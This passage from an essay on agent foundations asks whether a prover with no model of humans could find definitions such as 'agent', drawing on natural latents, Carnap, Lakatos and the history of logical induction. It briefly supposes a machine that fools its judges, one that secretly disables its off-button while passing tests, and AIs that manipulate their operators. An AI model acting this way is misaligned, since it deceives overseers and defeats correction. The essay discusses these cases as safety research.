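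The number of judgements grows quickly if nobody has drawn up a list. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million kinds of system. If any way of sorting them could be the right one, people would have to judge every kind. It is more reasonable to assume that the right definition is fairly short. Suppose it takes at most 100 bits to write down, so that there are about $2^{100}$ candidates, and that people judge cases drawn at random from some source. A definition that is wrong about more than 1% of the cases from that source agrees with $m$ judgements with probability below $0.99^m$. The probability that any such definition survives is then less than

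$$2^{100} \times 0.99^m,$$

which falls below 1% at about 7,400 judgements. This is a long list, but people have labelled much larger ones.

However, this calculation covers only new cases from the same source, and a strong optimizer may reach cases well outside it. A random sample of familiar systems could contain no ant colonies.

The examples also depend on human work done before the prover ran. People chose the two features and judged that ant colonies have one and lack the other. Suppose people also care whether a system's goal is its own or its designer's. They might then judge two systems with the same two features differently. The prover could show that no definition on its list fits those judgements, but nothing in its input would identify the missing feature.

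Whether these judgements amount to a human model is partly a matter of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a system that accurately predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. A definition fitted to people's judgements about agents is a very small model of the same kind, so by their standard the prover is no longer human-blind. But they worried mainly about a machine that learns to fool its judges, and ten answers about ants and robots would help it very little with that.

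If people choose a definition because it fits their judgements, its agreement with those judgements is no evidence that it is right. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who studies the material with one who studies past exams, whose score becomes a less and less reliable measure of what they know. People would have to test the definition on cases they had held back. Even then, if they kept rejecting definitions until one passed, they would be selecting partly for definitions that happen to please them. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise this problem in any cycle of testing and repair, but think it is milder than when the system itself optimizes against a model of its judges.

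People may also have no judgement to give about whether something is an agent. According to *a phylogeny of agents*, an essay on how different fields think about agency, an economist looking at an ant colony sees a market, a biologist sees a living organism, and a cognitive scientist sees a system that processes information. Each has good evidence and would insist on having found what is really going on. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, concludes that calling something an agent is a choice of model, which people make because it helps them predict the thing in a particular context. If so, there may be no fact about whether people meant "agent" to include ant colonies, and the prover would need a way to decide a case that their meaning left open.

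### How people decide new cases

Philosophers have a familiar procedure for choosing concepts, which Joe Carlsmith describes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. His example is knowledge. A philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, then tries the definition on odd cases. Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief, but most people would say this person doesn't know the time. The philosopher can change the definition, or keep it and give up the intuition. The philosopher gives some weight to intuitions and some to the simplicity and appeal of the general principle, but neither is decisive. Philosophers hope to reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which the principles and the judgements fit together.

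If this is how people choose definitions, a list of judged examples records opinions they may later revise. A prover that treated the list as fixed could reject a definition that people would eventually have accepted.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, has asked whether anyone could write this procedure down. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. A proof can settle a debate in mathematics, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of arguments and counterarguments after which people can be sure they are finished. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may keep changing its answer. The computer has solved the problem if it eventually settles on the correct answer, but nobody watching can tell whether it has made its last change.

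Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they have heard so far changes a hidden state of mind that affects how they propose and evaluate later. One approach is to train a machine to copy the evaluations and then search for whatever scores best. Dai thinks this could work, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it while ignoring the other two parts. There is little data on how people come up with ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Judged examples have the same limitation, since they record only evaluations made at one moment.

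In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai lists ways for AI to get philosophical questions right. People could solve the problems and program in the answers. They could learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of them. Only the last clearly requires the AI to have a model of people. Someone who fully understood philosophical reasoning could perhaps describe it without mentioning people, much as logicians wrote down rules of proof. Dai argues that nobody understands it that well, which implies that a prover with no model of people can't choose the concepts yet, but leaves open whether one ever could.

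Dai's older post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) supports this reading. It describes an agent that maximizes expected utility and starts from the universal distribution. Even if the agent were highly intelligent, it could never realise that the universal distribution was the wrong starting point, because its design gives it no way to question that choice. Dai suggests that the mistake would be objective, and that what counts as rational doesn't seem to depend on peculiarities of the human mind in the way that morality does. Dai is unsure how to check this intuition. If it is correct, people who want a definition of rational belief may need a machine that can question its own assumptions more than one that understands humans. A prover that only derives consequences from given axioms can't question its assumptions either.

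*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is not mainly about words or concepts. In his view, someone who studies knowledge is interested in knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist is interested in birds and not in the word "bird". Whether a definition of agency is right would then be a fact about agents, and an AI that could do the other sciences could probably do philosophy too. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. One commenter pointed out that the other sciences have at least rough formal accounts of their methods, such as logic for mathematics, and that philosophy has nothing like them. Another doubted that parthood is as distinct from our concept of parthood as birds are from our concept of birds. Agency looks more like parthood than like birds here, since people who disagree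 about whether the ant colony is an agent agree about what the ants do.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues, more optimistically, that AI can plausibly mimic whatever allows humans to know philosophical truths. This may well be true of AI in general, but a machine that mimics human judgement has a model of humans, so the argument does not extend to a human-blind prover, which lacks one.

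### Carnap's requirements

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, took a more relaxed view of matching. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one "explication". He required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other requirements allow.

Judging similarity takes knowledge of people, because it depends on how they used the old concept. Judging exactness doesn't, since any definition in a language like Lean is exact. Judging simplicity doesn't either, once somebody has chosen the language in which to measure it. Fruitfulness is harder to classify. For Carnap, a concept is fruitful if it allows people to state many general laws or theorems. A prover could find theorems about each candidate definition, but somebody has to decide which theorems are worth having, as Ota and colleagues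 did for their agent.

Carnap didn't require a new concept to closely match the one it replaces. His example was the concept of a fish. People used to count whales as fish, but zoologists replaced that concept with a better one, which excludes whales because the remaining animals have far more in common.

This considerably weakens the argument from the two towns. In the ant colony example, the four definitions that fitted people's judgements are all similar enough to the ordinary notion of an agent to be candidates. If a rich theory followed from "reroutes" and very little from the others, Carnap's requirements would favour "reroutes" without anyone having to decide whether the ant colony is an agent. Similarity still matters, because without it the prover could define something other than agency. The mathematical concept of a group, for example, is exact, simple and extremely fruitful, but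 it isn't a definition of agency. The prover needs to know roughly what people mean by "agent", and a short list of examples may be enough for that.

How far a definition can safely depart from what people meant depends on its use. Defining fish to exclude whales harms nobody. Carlsmith argues that concepts in AI safety don't need to match people's concepts perfectly either. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty could still be honest in every case that matters, particularly if it isn't trying to be as honest as possible, which would push it towards strange cases. But he thinks the boundaries of some concepts matter a lot, and his main example is manipulation. He would count it as an existential catastrophe if AIs came to manipulate people systematically, and people understand poorly where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A definition of manipulation that omitted something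 people care about would be a failure, even if many theorems could be proved from it.

Examples that people have judged may also be unreliable for this concept. Carlsmith describes an AI that is unsure whether some way of dealing with people is manipulative. It can predict that they will approve if it describes the case one way and object if it describes it another way. The AI can't ask them without choosing a description, and that choice may itself be manipulative.

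## The view that the right concepts can be found without modelling people

In February 2021, Garrabrant and Shah discussed whether AI could do useful scientific work without modelling people. Garrabrant asked Shah to imagine "some core of how to make decisions" that people use but that isn't specific to them, and that nobody can yet write as code. He was considering a training scheme in which people split hard problems into easier ones and an AI learns from the results. He thought that if people do this using a general skill, the scheme should work almost as well on physics problems with well-intentioned aliens replacing the people. What people do would then be evidence about how to make good decisions in general.

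Garrabrant didn't know whether people have such a core. Shah suspected that good reasoning is messy, without neat principles, and that nobody can sharply separate it from what humans want, though he warned that he was stating his views more confidently than he held them. He said that if there is no correct way to judge reasoning independently of people, an AI that learns from feedback on its reasoning will absorb a lot of information about them. A prover that doesn't model people could hope to define good decision-making only if Garrabrant's core exists.

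### Concepts that the world supplies

Wentworth has a more general reason to expect that minds with no interest in people would arrive at many human concepts. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he divides his natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many different kinds of mind in the physical world will converge on roughly the same concepts. The second is that these are mostly the concepts people use, and the third is that they mostly consist of information about one part of the world that still matters far away from it.

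A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but someone who wants to pick it up needs only six numbers for its position and orientation, plus a few for the lid. Noise wipes out nearly all other information about the particles before it reaches the other side of the room. Wentworth's telephone theorem is a result of this kind for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Over long enough distances, the only information that stays relevant is information that is passed along almost perfectly.

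He also cites how babies learn words. An image file of a million bits can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and a rule for recognizing apples could in principle treat each of them separately. A baby who considered every such rule would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples, but real babies need one or two, so they must already have a short list of possible meanings. People choosing a definition of "agent" need such a list too. If Wentworth is right, the list comes from the world, and a machine could draw it up by studying the world.

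### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of this precise in *Natural Latents*, where they ask when one observer can be sure that another observer's concepts contain their own. The observers explain what they see with latents, which are hidden variables such as the temperature of a gas. Two observers, Alice and Bob, both see $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be two chunks of the gas, and make the same predictions about them, but they may use different latents to do it.

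A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once someone knows its value:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

A variable $\Lambda$ satisfies *redundancy* if $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone each determine it, meaning that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies redundancy and also makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent once $\Lambda$ is known. Temperature comes close in a gas at equilibrium, because every sizeable chunk gives the same reading, and the detailed motions of two well-separated chunks are unrelated once the temperature is fixed.

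The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and another latent $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Suppose Bob knows the value of $\Lambda$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so anything he computes from $X_1$ alone is independent of anything he computes from $X_2$ alone. But he can compute $\Lambda'$ either way, so $\Lambda'$ must be independent of itself. This is possible only if $\Lambda'$ has a single possible value, since otherwise learning its value would change the probabilities Bob assigns to it. So Bob already knows $\Lambda'$.

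Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of which variables depend on which, and *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof in the language of information theory. In that language, the theorem also covers latents that only nearly meet the conditions:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

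The left side is Bob's remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. On the right, the first term measures how far $\Lambda$ falls short of mediation, and the other two measure how far $\Lambda'$ falls short of redundancy. If all three are small, Bob's uncertainty is also small.

So if Alice's latent is natural, it is determined by any latent that Bob could use to explain the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If both their latents are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be determined by whatever latent Bob chooses. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, since it trivially satisfies mediation, or he could choose $X_2$, so each of them alone must determine Alice's latent.

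### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of landing heads, and somebody flips it in two batches of 100. Let $X_1$ be the first batch and $X_2$ the second. The table compares four latents that an observer might use. The middle column gives the information the batches still share once the observer knows the latent, which is zero under perfect mediation. The last column gives the observer's remaining uncertainty about the latent after seeing only the second batch, which is zero under perfect redundancy.

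| Latent | Information still shared | Uncertainty after the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | 0 bits | less than a billionth of a bit |
| Number of heads in the first batch | 0 bits | about 4 bits |
| Every flip in the first batch | 0 bits | about 72 bits |
| Nothing at all | about 1 bit | 0 bits |

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the observer knows the bias. It satisfies redundancy almost exactly, because a single batch is almost always enough to tell which coin it came from. A batch from the 20% coin has about 20 heads, and fewer than one such batch in 40 billion has 50 or more.

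The number of heads in the first batch also satisfies mediation. The first batch gives information about the second only through what it reveals about the bias, and the number of heads contains everything the first batch reveals about the bias. But nobody can work out this number from the second batch. Someone who sees 23 heads there knows that the coin is the 20% one, but their best guess for the first batch, 20 heads, is right only about one time in ten.

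If Alice thinks in terms of the bias and Bob in terms of the number of heads in the first batch, Bob's concept contains hers. If he has counted 17 heads, he knows the bias is 20%, but Alice can't work out the 17 from the bias. For everybody else's concepts to contain his, Bob would have to keep only whether his count is above or below 50.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a messier example, in which a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Their shared concept is the median of a batch, meaning whether most of its flips were heads. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

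### Limits of the theorems

Whether the coin's bias is a natural latent also depends on how the observers divide up what they see. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single flips instead of batches, the bias isn't a natural latent, because one flip leaves 0.72 of the original one bit of uncertainty about it. Similarly, a single molecule doesn't reveal the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division, and recommend large chunks because they give much smaller errors.

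For many pairs of observations, no exact natural latent exists. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two weather stations that report only "rain" or "dry" agree nine days in ten. A perfectly redundant latent would have to be computable from either report alone. Since either station sometimes reports rain when the other reports dry, only a constant qualifies, and a constant doesn't explain why the stations usually agree. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the observations are independent given the value of some constraint that always holds between them.

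The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but not small disagreements about predictions. Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample themselves, which goes roughly like this. Alice believes a cable copies a million-bit message perfectly, except for a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance that it is dead and outputs a blank. Bob believes it is dead. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty. Yet by a standard measure their predictions are only 50 bits apart, and one blank output would convince Alice that Bob is right.

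Lorell and Wentworth also published a false theorem about how well redundancy survives when a latent is replaced with a fresh random draw based on the data. About two months later, Lorell (2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found the error. The agreement theorem doesn't rely on this result. The researchers had exact definitions and still got a proof wrong, so a strong prover would have been useful. But Lorell repaired the result by measuring error with a different distance between probability distributions, which is a choice of definition.

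Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of the telephone theorem and a related result, but found that the earlier mathematics also left several key claims of Wentworth's programme without theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed. He had assumed, from experience with physics, that whatever information survives over a distance can be summarized in a few numbers, and he conceded that this is arguably false in general. Without that assumption, a natural concept could be far too large for anyone to use, and a mind with limited memory would have to choose which part of it to keep.

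*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis more directly, and covers much of the same ground as an earlier post arguing that abstractions depend on the observer. In the discussion, its author asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems that haven't converged on the same abstractions don't. This is a reasonable complaint about the claim that "many minds" will converge, which doesn't specify how many or which. It doesn't apply to the agreement theorem, which has exact conditions. But the theorem guarantees only that a natural concept will be contained in other observers' concepts, not that they will ever single it out.

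### Do AI systems converge on the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is common in practice. They cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which proposed that neural networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). Researchers have since tested the hypothesis more carefully.

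Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 204 pairs of models, each with a language model from one of three families and a vision model from one of five. They gave the vision models 1,024 images and the language models the accompanying texts. Each model turns an input into a long list of numbers, which gives the input a position in a space. If two models organize the world in the same way, images that lie close together in one space should have texts that lie close together in the other.

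Gröger and colleagues used two kinds of measure. A global measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of the points. A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models agree on. Larger models get higher global scores even when they have nothing in common. They use longer lists of numbers, which raises the score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and studies usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

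The correction removed most of the evidence for global convergence. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models therefore match more closely on which things are similar, but not on how similar they are. The same pattern appeared when the team compared language models with models trained on video. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reached the same conclusion using a different distance measure, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging on.

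Agreement about neighbours is still substantial, and it is roughly what someone would need to agree that oaks belong with birches. But this is agreement about inputs, and there is less evidence that models share concepts for reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their representations were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and were most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random parameters had a CKA score of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design and not from anything they learned. (Since CKA is one of the measures that size can inflate, the exact figures deserve some caution.)

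*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure doesn't establish what a representation is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a state inside a network appears for dogs and also for foxes at dusk, it could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Even if two networks shared the state and its neighbours, that might not settle which it represents.

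For a human-blind prover, the main weakness of this evidence is that all these models learned from material people produced. The language models learned from human writing. Some of the vision models learned from human labels or captions, and the rest learned from pictures people chose to take. The models may agree because they learned about the same world or because they learned from the same human sources, and the experiments don't separate these explanations. A better test would use systems that learn only from physical measurements or from mathematics. The agent that Ota and colleagues trained on bare logical axioms comes closer, but it found theorems and had no way to form new concepts.

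### From "tree" to "agent"

Even if "tree" is a natural concept, it doesn't follow that "agent" is. Wentworth classes "water bottle" as a physical abstraction, and information and agency as mathematical ones. He thinks finding the physical ones may take a lot of data about our particular world. He expects the mathematical ones to be easier, since they require only a theory of abstraction and "the rest is just math".

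This would help a prover, which has no data about the world and so might never find "tree" but could find "agent". However, the evidence on neural networks concerns concepts like "tree". The theorems are also about probabilities, and Wentworth said in the interview that his framework doesn't handle mathematical concepts, such as the group, at all. Whether some structure is a group isn't uncertain in the way that the bias of a coin is, so it is unclear what it would mean for a mathematical concept to make two observations independent. He expected the framework to generalize once somebody found the right language, probably category theory, but doubted that anybody alive understood category theory well enough. Garrabrant described a similar gap to Shah. He wanted to detect human models by looking for something like mutual information between a machine and people, but thought that the right concept,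 perhaps a "logical mutual information", hadn't been invented yet.

Another way to extend the case is to treat goals as physical, like temperature. Suppose a delivery robot has the same destination on Monday and Tuesday, either the kitchen or the workshop. An observer can learn the destination from either day's route, and once the observer knows it, Monday's detours don't help predict Tuesday's. The destination is then a natural latent over the two days, just as the coin's bias is a natural latent over the two batches of flips.

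But consider a wind-up toy that always rolls north or always rolls south. Its direction is a natural latent for the same reasons, and few people would call it a goal. Unlike the toy, the robot would find another route if somebody blocked its usual one. An observer who never sees a blocked route gets the same kind of latent in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to decide to observe responses to obstacles, and in doing so they choose part of the definition of a goal.

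"Accepts correction" is harder still. A machine's tendency to stop when somebody presses a button might be a stable disposition that any week of tests reveals. But a machine that stops unless it can secretly disable the button could behave identically in every test where it has no opportunity to do so. The observations would then support a single natural latent, "stops when pressed", that covers both machines. The concept that people want distinguishes them, and it also refers to operators, whom a prover knows nothing about. (Some researchers think that a disposition to accept correction would arise among any cooperating problem-solvers, which would be a separate reason to call the concept natural.)

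Some concepts may be natural only because people exist. "Weekend" helps predict traffic, electricity use and the contents of inboxes, so a mind studying Earth would probably need it even if it had no special interest in people. If "manipulation" or "legitimate instruction" is natural in this sense, a machine could discover it without being told what people want, but it would have to model people to do so.

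Finding the concept of agency in pure mathematics could also weaken the safety case for the prover. In the 2021 discussion, a participant pointed out that an AI reasoning about agents in general might learn to manipulate whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found such reasoning "already scary, but not as scary" as modelling people. Shah thought anyone trying to exclude dangerous reasoning would probably want to exclude reasoning about agency too. A prover restricted in this way couldn't look for the definitions that agent foundations needs most.

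### Having a concept and knowing that it is the right one

Even if these difficulties have solutions and "agent" is a natural concept that a human-blind prover could find, observers who share natural latents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. If Alice uses an unfamiliar word while holding the coin, Bob can't tell from the theorem whether she means its bias, its metal or the year stamped on it. A baby learns "apple" from one example because somebody holds up an apple and says the word.

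A prover might list 1,000 natural concepts that apply to systems which act on the world, and it could prove that each meets the conditions. It could not prove which of them people mean by "agent", because that is not a formal statement. Someone would still have to pick out the right entry, though this could take as few as ten well-chosen questions, far less work than also writing the list. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it would therefore remove most, but not all, of the human work in choosing a definition.

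The remaining choice can matter, because two nearby concepts may both be natural. When asked about whales, Wentworth said that they belong at least partly to both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster, and that which category is more useful depends on the purpose. Grouping whales with fish is more informative for studying body shapes, while grouping them with mammals is more informative for studying genes or metabolism. Carnap's zoologists could choose between the two categories because they knew what they wanted the concept for. A human-blind prover that found two natural concepts of correction would need somebody to tell it what the definition was for.

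## The view that proofs produce the definitions

In the arguments so far, a human or machine settles on a definition first and proves things about it afterwards. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematics rarely happens in that order. His *Proofs and Refutations*, published as articles in 1963 and 1964 and as a book in 1976, is a dialogue in which a teacher and some pupils try to prove a formula about solids. They keep finding solids for which the formula fails, and end up with a definition that none of them could have written at the start.

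The formula, due to Leonhard Euler, concerns solids with flat faces. If $V$ is the number of corners, $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. If the surface were made of rubber, we could cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. With one face gone, the count for the flat network should be 1. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle doesn't change the count, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Removing triangles from the border one at a time doesn't change it either, because each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

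One pupil then proposes a cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Another pupil objects that it isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and this solid has two. This definition saves the formula until somebody joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. A stricter definition excludes the joined tetrahedra, but then somebody brings a square picture frame, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The class could go on banning solids in this way without learning why the formula holds.

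The teacher makes the repair by asking which step of the proof the hollow cube breaks. If someone cuts a face out of the outer surface, that surface can be stretched flat, but the inner one is still a closed box. The picture frame can't be stretched flat either. The proof therefore suggests defining a "simple" polyhedron as one whose surface can be stretched flat after losing one face, a definition nobody would have thought of by looking at cubes and pyramids. The step with the diagonals needs a similar repair, because a small cube glued to the middle of a larger one's top leaves a ring-shaped face, and the count is 3.

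If agent foundations works like this, a better prover would also speed up the search for definitions, because it would find the awkward cases and the broken steps sooner. But Lakatos's pupils could define polyhedra to suit the proof because nothing outside the classroom depended on which solids counted, and people working on AI safety don't have that freedom.

### How Garrabrant found logical induction

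Agent foundations has one well-documented case of its own, the problem of logical priors, which are the probabilities a reasoner should give to unsettled mathematical sentences. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide these, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

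*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collects 17 requirements that people had proposed for good reasoning of this kind, some dating from the 1950s and 1960s. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant describes how he reached a solution. In 2013 he devised a way of assigning probabilities and told Abram Demski about it. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal of his own. The two worked on it until 2014, when they gave it up after realising that learning "A implies B" could drastically lower the probability of B. This is absurd, since "A implies B" rules out only cases in which B is false.

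That August, people at MIRI discussed the probability that a very late digit of π is 0. It should presumably be 1/10, as long as nobody has a quick way to compute the digit. Garrabrant turned this intuition into what he called the Benford test, which requires an algorithm to converge to the right frequency for any sequence of sentences that looks random to fast programs. For example, it should give about 30% to the claim that a certain enormous number begins with a 1, because leading digits tend to be 1 about that often. His group failed to pass the test for about six months. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes one failed attempt, inspired by the universal distribution, only because the failure is "surprising and insightful".

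In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed the Benford test, though he called it "really hacky and ugly". He then noticed that the probability it gave a single sentence might never settle. Demski's older algorithm did settle on consistent beliefs in the limit, but it had not passed the Benford test. Garrabrant next wanted an algorithm that did both. Over the following months he defined an intermediate goal without knowing how to reach it, and Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's algorithm reached it. Garrabrant also met a harder version of the Benford test, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for something else.

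In February 2016, while walking to work, he saw that both goals were special cases of one condition. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices and requires that no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the prices each day and bets whenever they like can make unlimited winnings. One kind of gambler profits if the reasoner fails the Benford test, and another profits if its beliefs are inconsistent in the limit. The same day, he and Taylor proved that suitable prices exist. They spent another six months tidying the theory but hardly needed to improve the algorithm.

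### What the logical induction criterion requires

In the finished version, a market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on each day $n$. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow source of proofs, such as a community of mathematicians, keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for choosing how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

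Suppose the market always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the most the trader could have lost before then is $4.50. On day 10 its ten shares are worth $10 and have cost $5, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. They find the possible values of a trader's shares by considering every assignment of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

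This also covers bets that nobody ever settles. Suppose someone can prove "A or B" but can never prove A or B individually. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10, whichever of the two is true.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. The main theorem is that for any source of proofs, some program computes prices that satisfy the criterion. The construction merges all the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader has no profitable trade.

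Garrabrant and colleagues aimed at only two of the 17 requirements, that a program can compute the probabilities and that nobody can exploit them in practice, and ten others followed. Prices settle down because if the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could exploit the market by buying low and selling high forever. A similar argument shows that the market can price theorems accurately before they are proved. If a fast program generates an endless list of theorems that are easy to write down but slow to prove, the market eventually gives the $n$th theorem a price near $1 by day $n$, even if its proof takes until day $2^n$. Otherwise a trader could keep buying theorems below their value, waiting for each proof before making the next purchase.

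In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Aaronson described the scheme as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures" and put the paper at 130 pages. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation of a simple idea followed by a book of theorems, since the idea can be stated in one sentence. Its central proof took a day.

But in the 32 months before that day, Garrabrant was mostly trying to build algorithms that met exact requirements, and the criterion came to him as a generalization of two requirements he already knew how to meet separately. A strong prover could probably have saved some of that time, for instance by finding an algorithm that passed the Benford test or by showing earlier that the 2013 proposal misbehaved. It could not have supplied the judgement that each possible value of a late digit of π deserves a probability of 1/10, and Garrabrant might not have seen the common pattern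 if a machine had given him the two algorithms. Garrabrant and colleagues also call older arguments about betting a key inspiration for the market idea. In the 1930s, Frank Ramsey's and Bruno de Finetti's arguments had justified ordinary probability by showing that anyone who breaks its rules will accept bets that are sure to lose.

This is one researcher's account of a success, and proof attempts that produce no definition are rarely written up. It does show that the work alternated between proofs and definitions, and that people decided what the proofs were supposed to achieve.

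### What a prover can return about a definition

A prover can return several kinds of result about a proposed definition, and they call for different responses.

A proof may show that nothing satisfies the definition. Nothing would satisfy the logical induction criterion, for example, if it allowed every trader. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys a share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise makes at least 50 cents whatever the price is. Given enough such sentences, the trader could exploit any market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of a trader's order to change continuously with the price. If the trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, and the market can choose that price. They interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely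 traders can read prices. As with the hollow cube, the definition was changed at the point where the proof broke.

A definition can also have the opposite fault, that everything satisfies it. If an agent is anything whose behaviour is the best possible for some utility function, then even a rock is an agent, because for any behaviour there is a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads one of the most mathematical research programmes in agent foundations, discusses this difficulty in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023). Other researchers concluded that it is essentially impossible to infer a utility function from behaviour alone, but she argues that it is possible and conjectures conditions under which an agent's behaviour would determine its utility function.

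A commenter gave a counterexample to Kosoy's conjecture by pointing out that an AI playing Go would use the same winning strategy if some weird position it never reaches were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Its behaviour therefore can't determine its utility function exactly. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested ways to fix it. Another comment argued, with a proof, that a further version also fails. In a separate exchange, a commenter claimed to have a counterexample to her statement that any computable utility function is continuous, and she showed that the function wasn't computable. A prover would be useful for all of this, since each dispute was about what follows from a definition that was already exact.

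An impossibility theorem shows that requirements which each look reasonable can't all hold. One of the 17 requirements is that as a reasoner sees more and more instances of a general claim, its confidence in the claim should approach certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no reasoner can meet this requirement while also being computable and consistent in the limit, and they gave it up. The proof establishes that something has to go, but it doesn't determine which requirement matters least. (Researchers have proved similar clashes between requirements for an AI that accepts shutdown.)

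A characterization theorem shows that exactly one kind of object meets a set of requirements. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles obey a few rules, the person acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Claude Shannon's theorem about his measure of information has the same form. Within agent foundations, Wentworth and Lorell's result is close to a characterization theorem, since only a natural latent is sure to be contained in whatever explanation another observer uses. Such theorems let researchers choose rules instead of choosing a definition directly, and the rules may be easier to judge.

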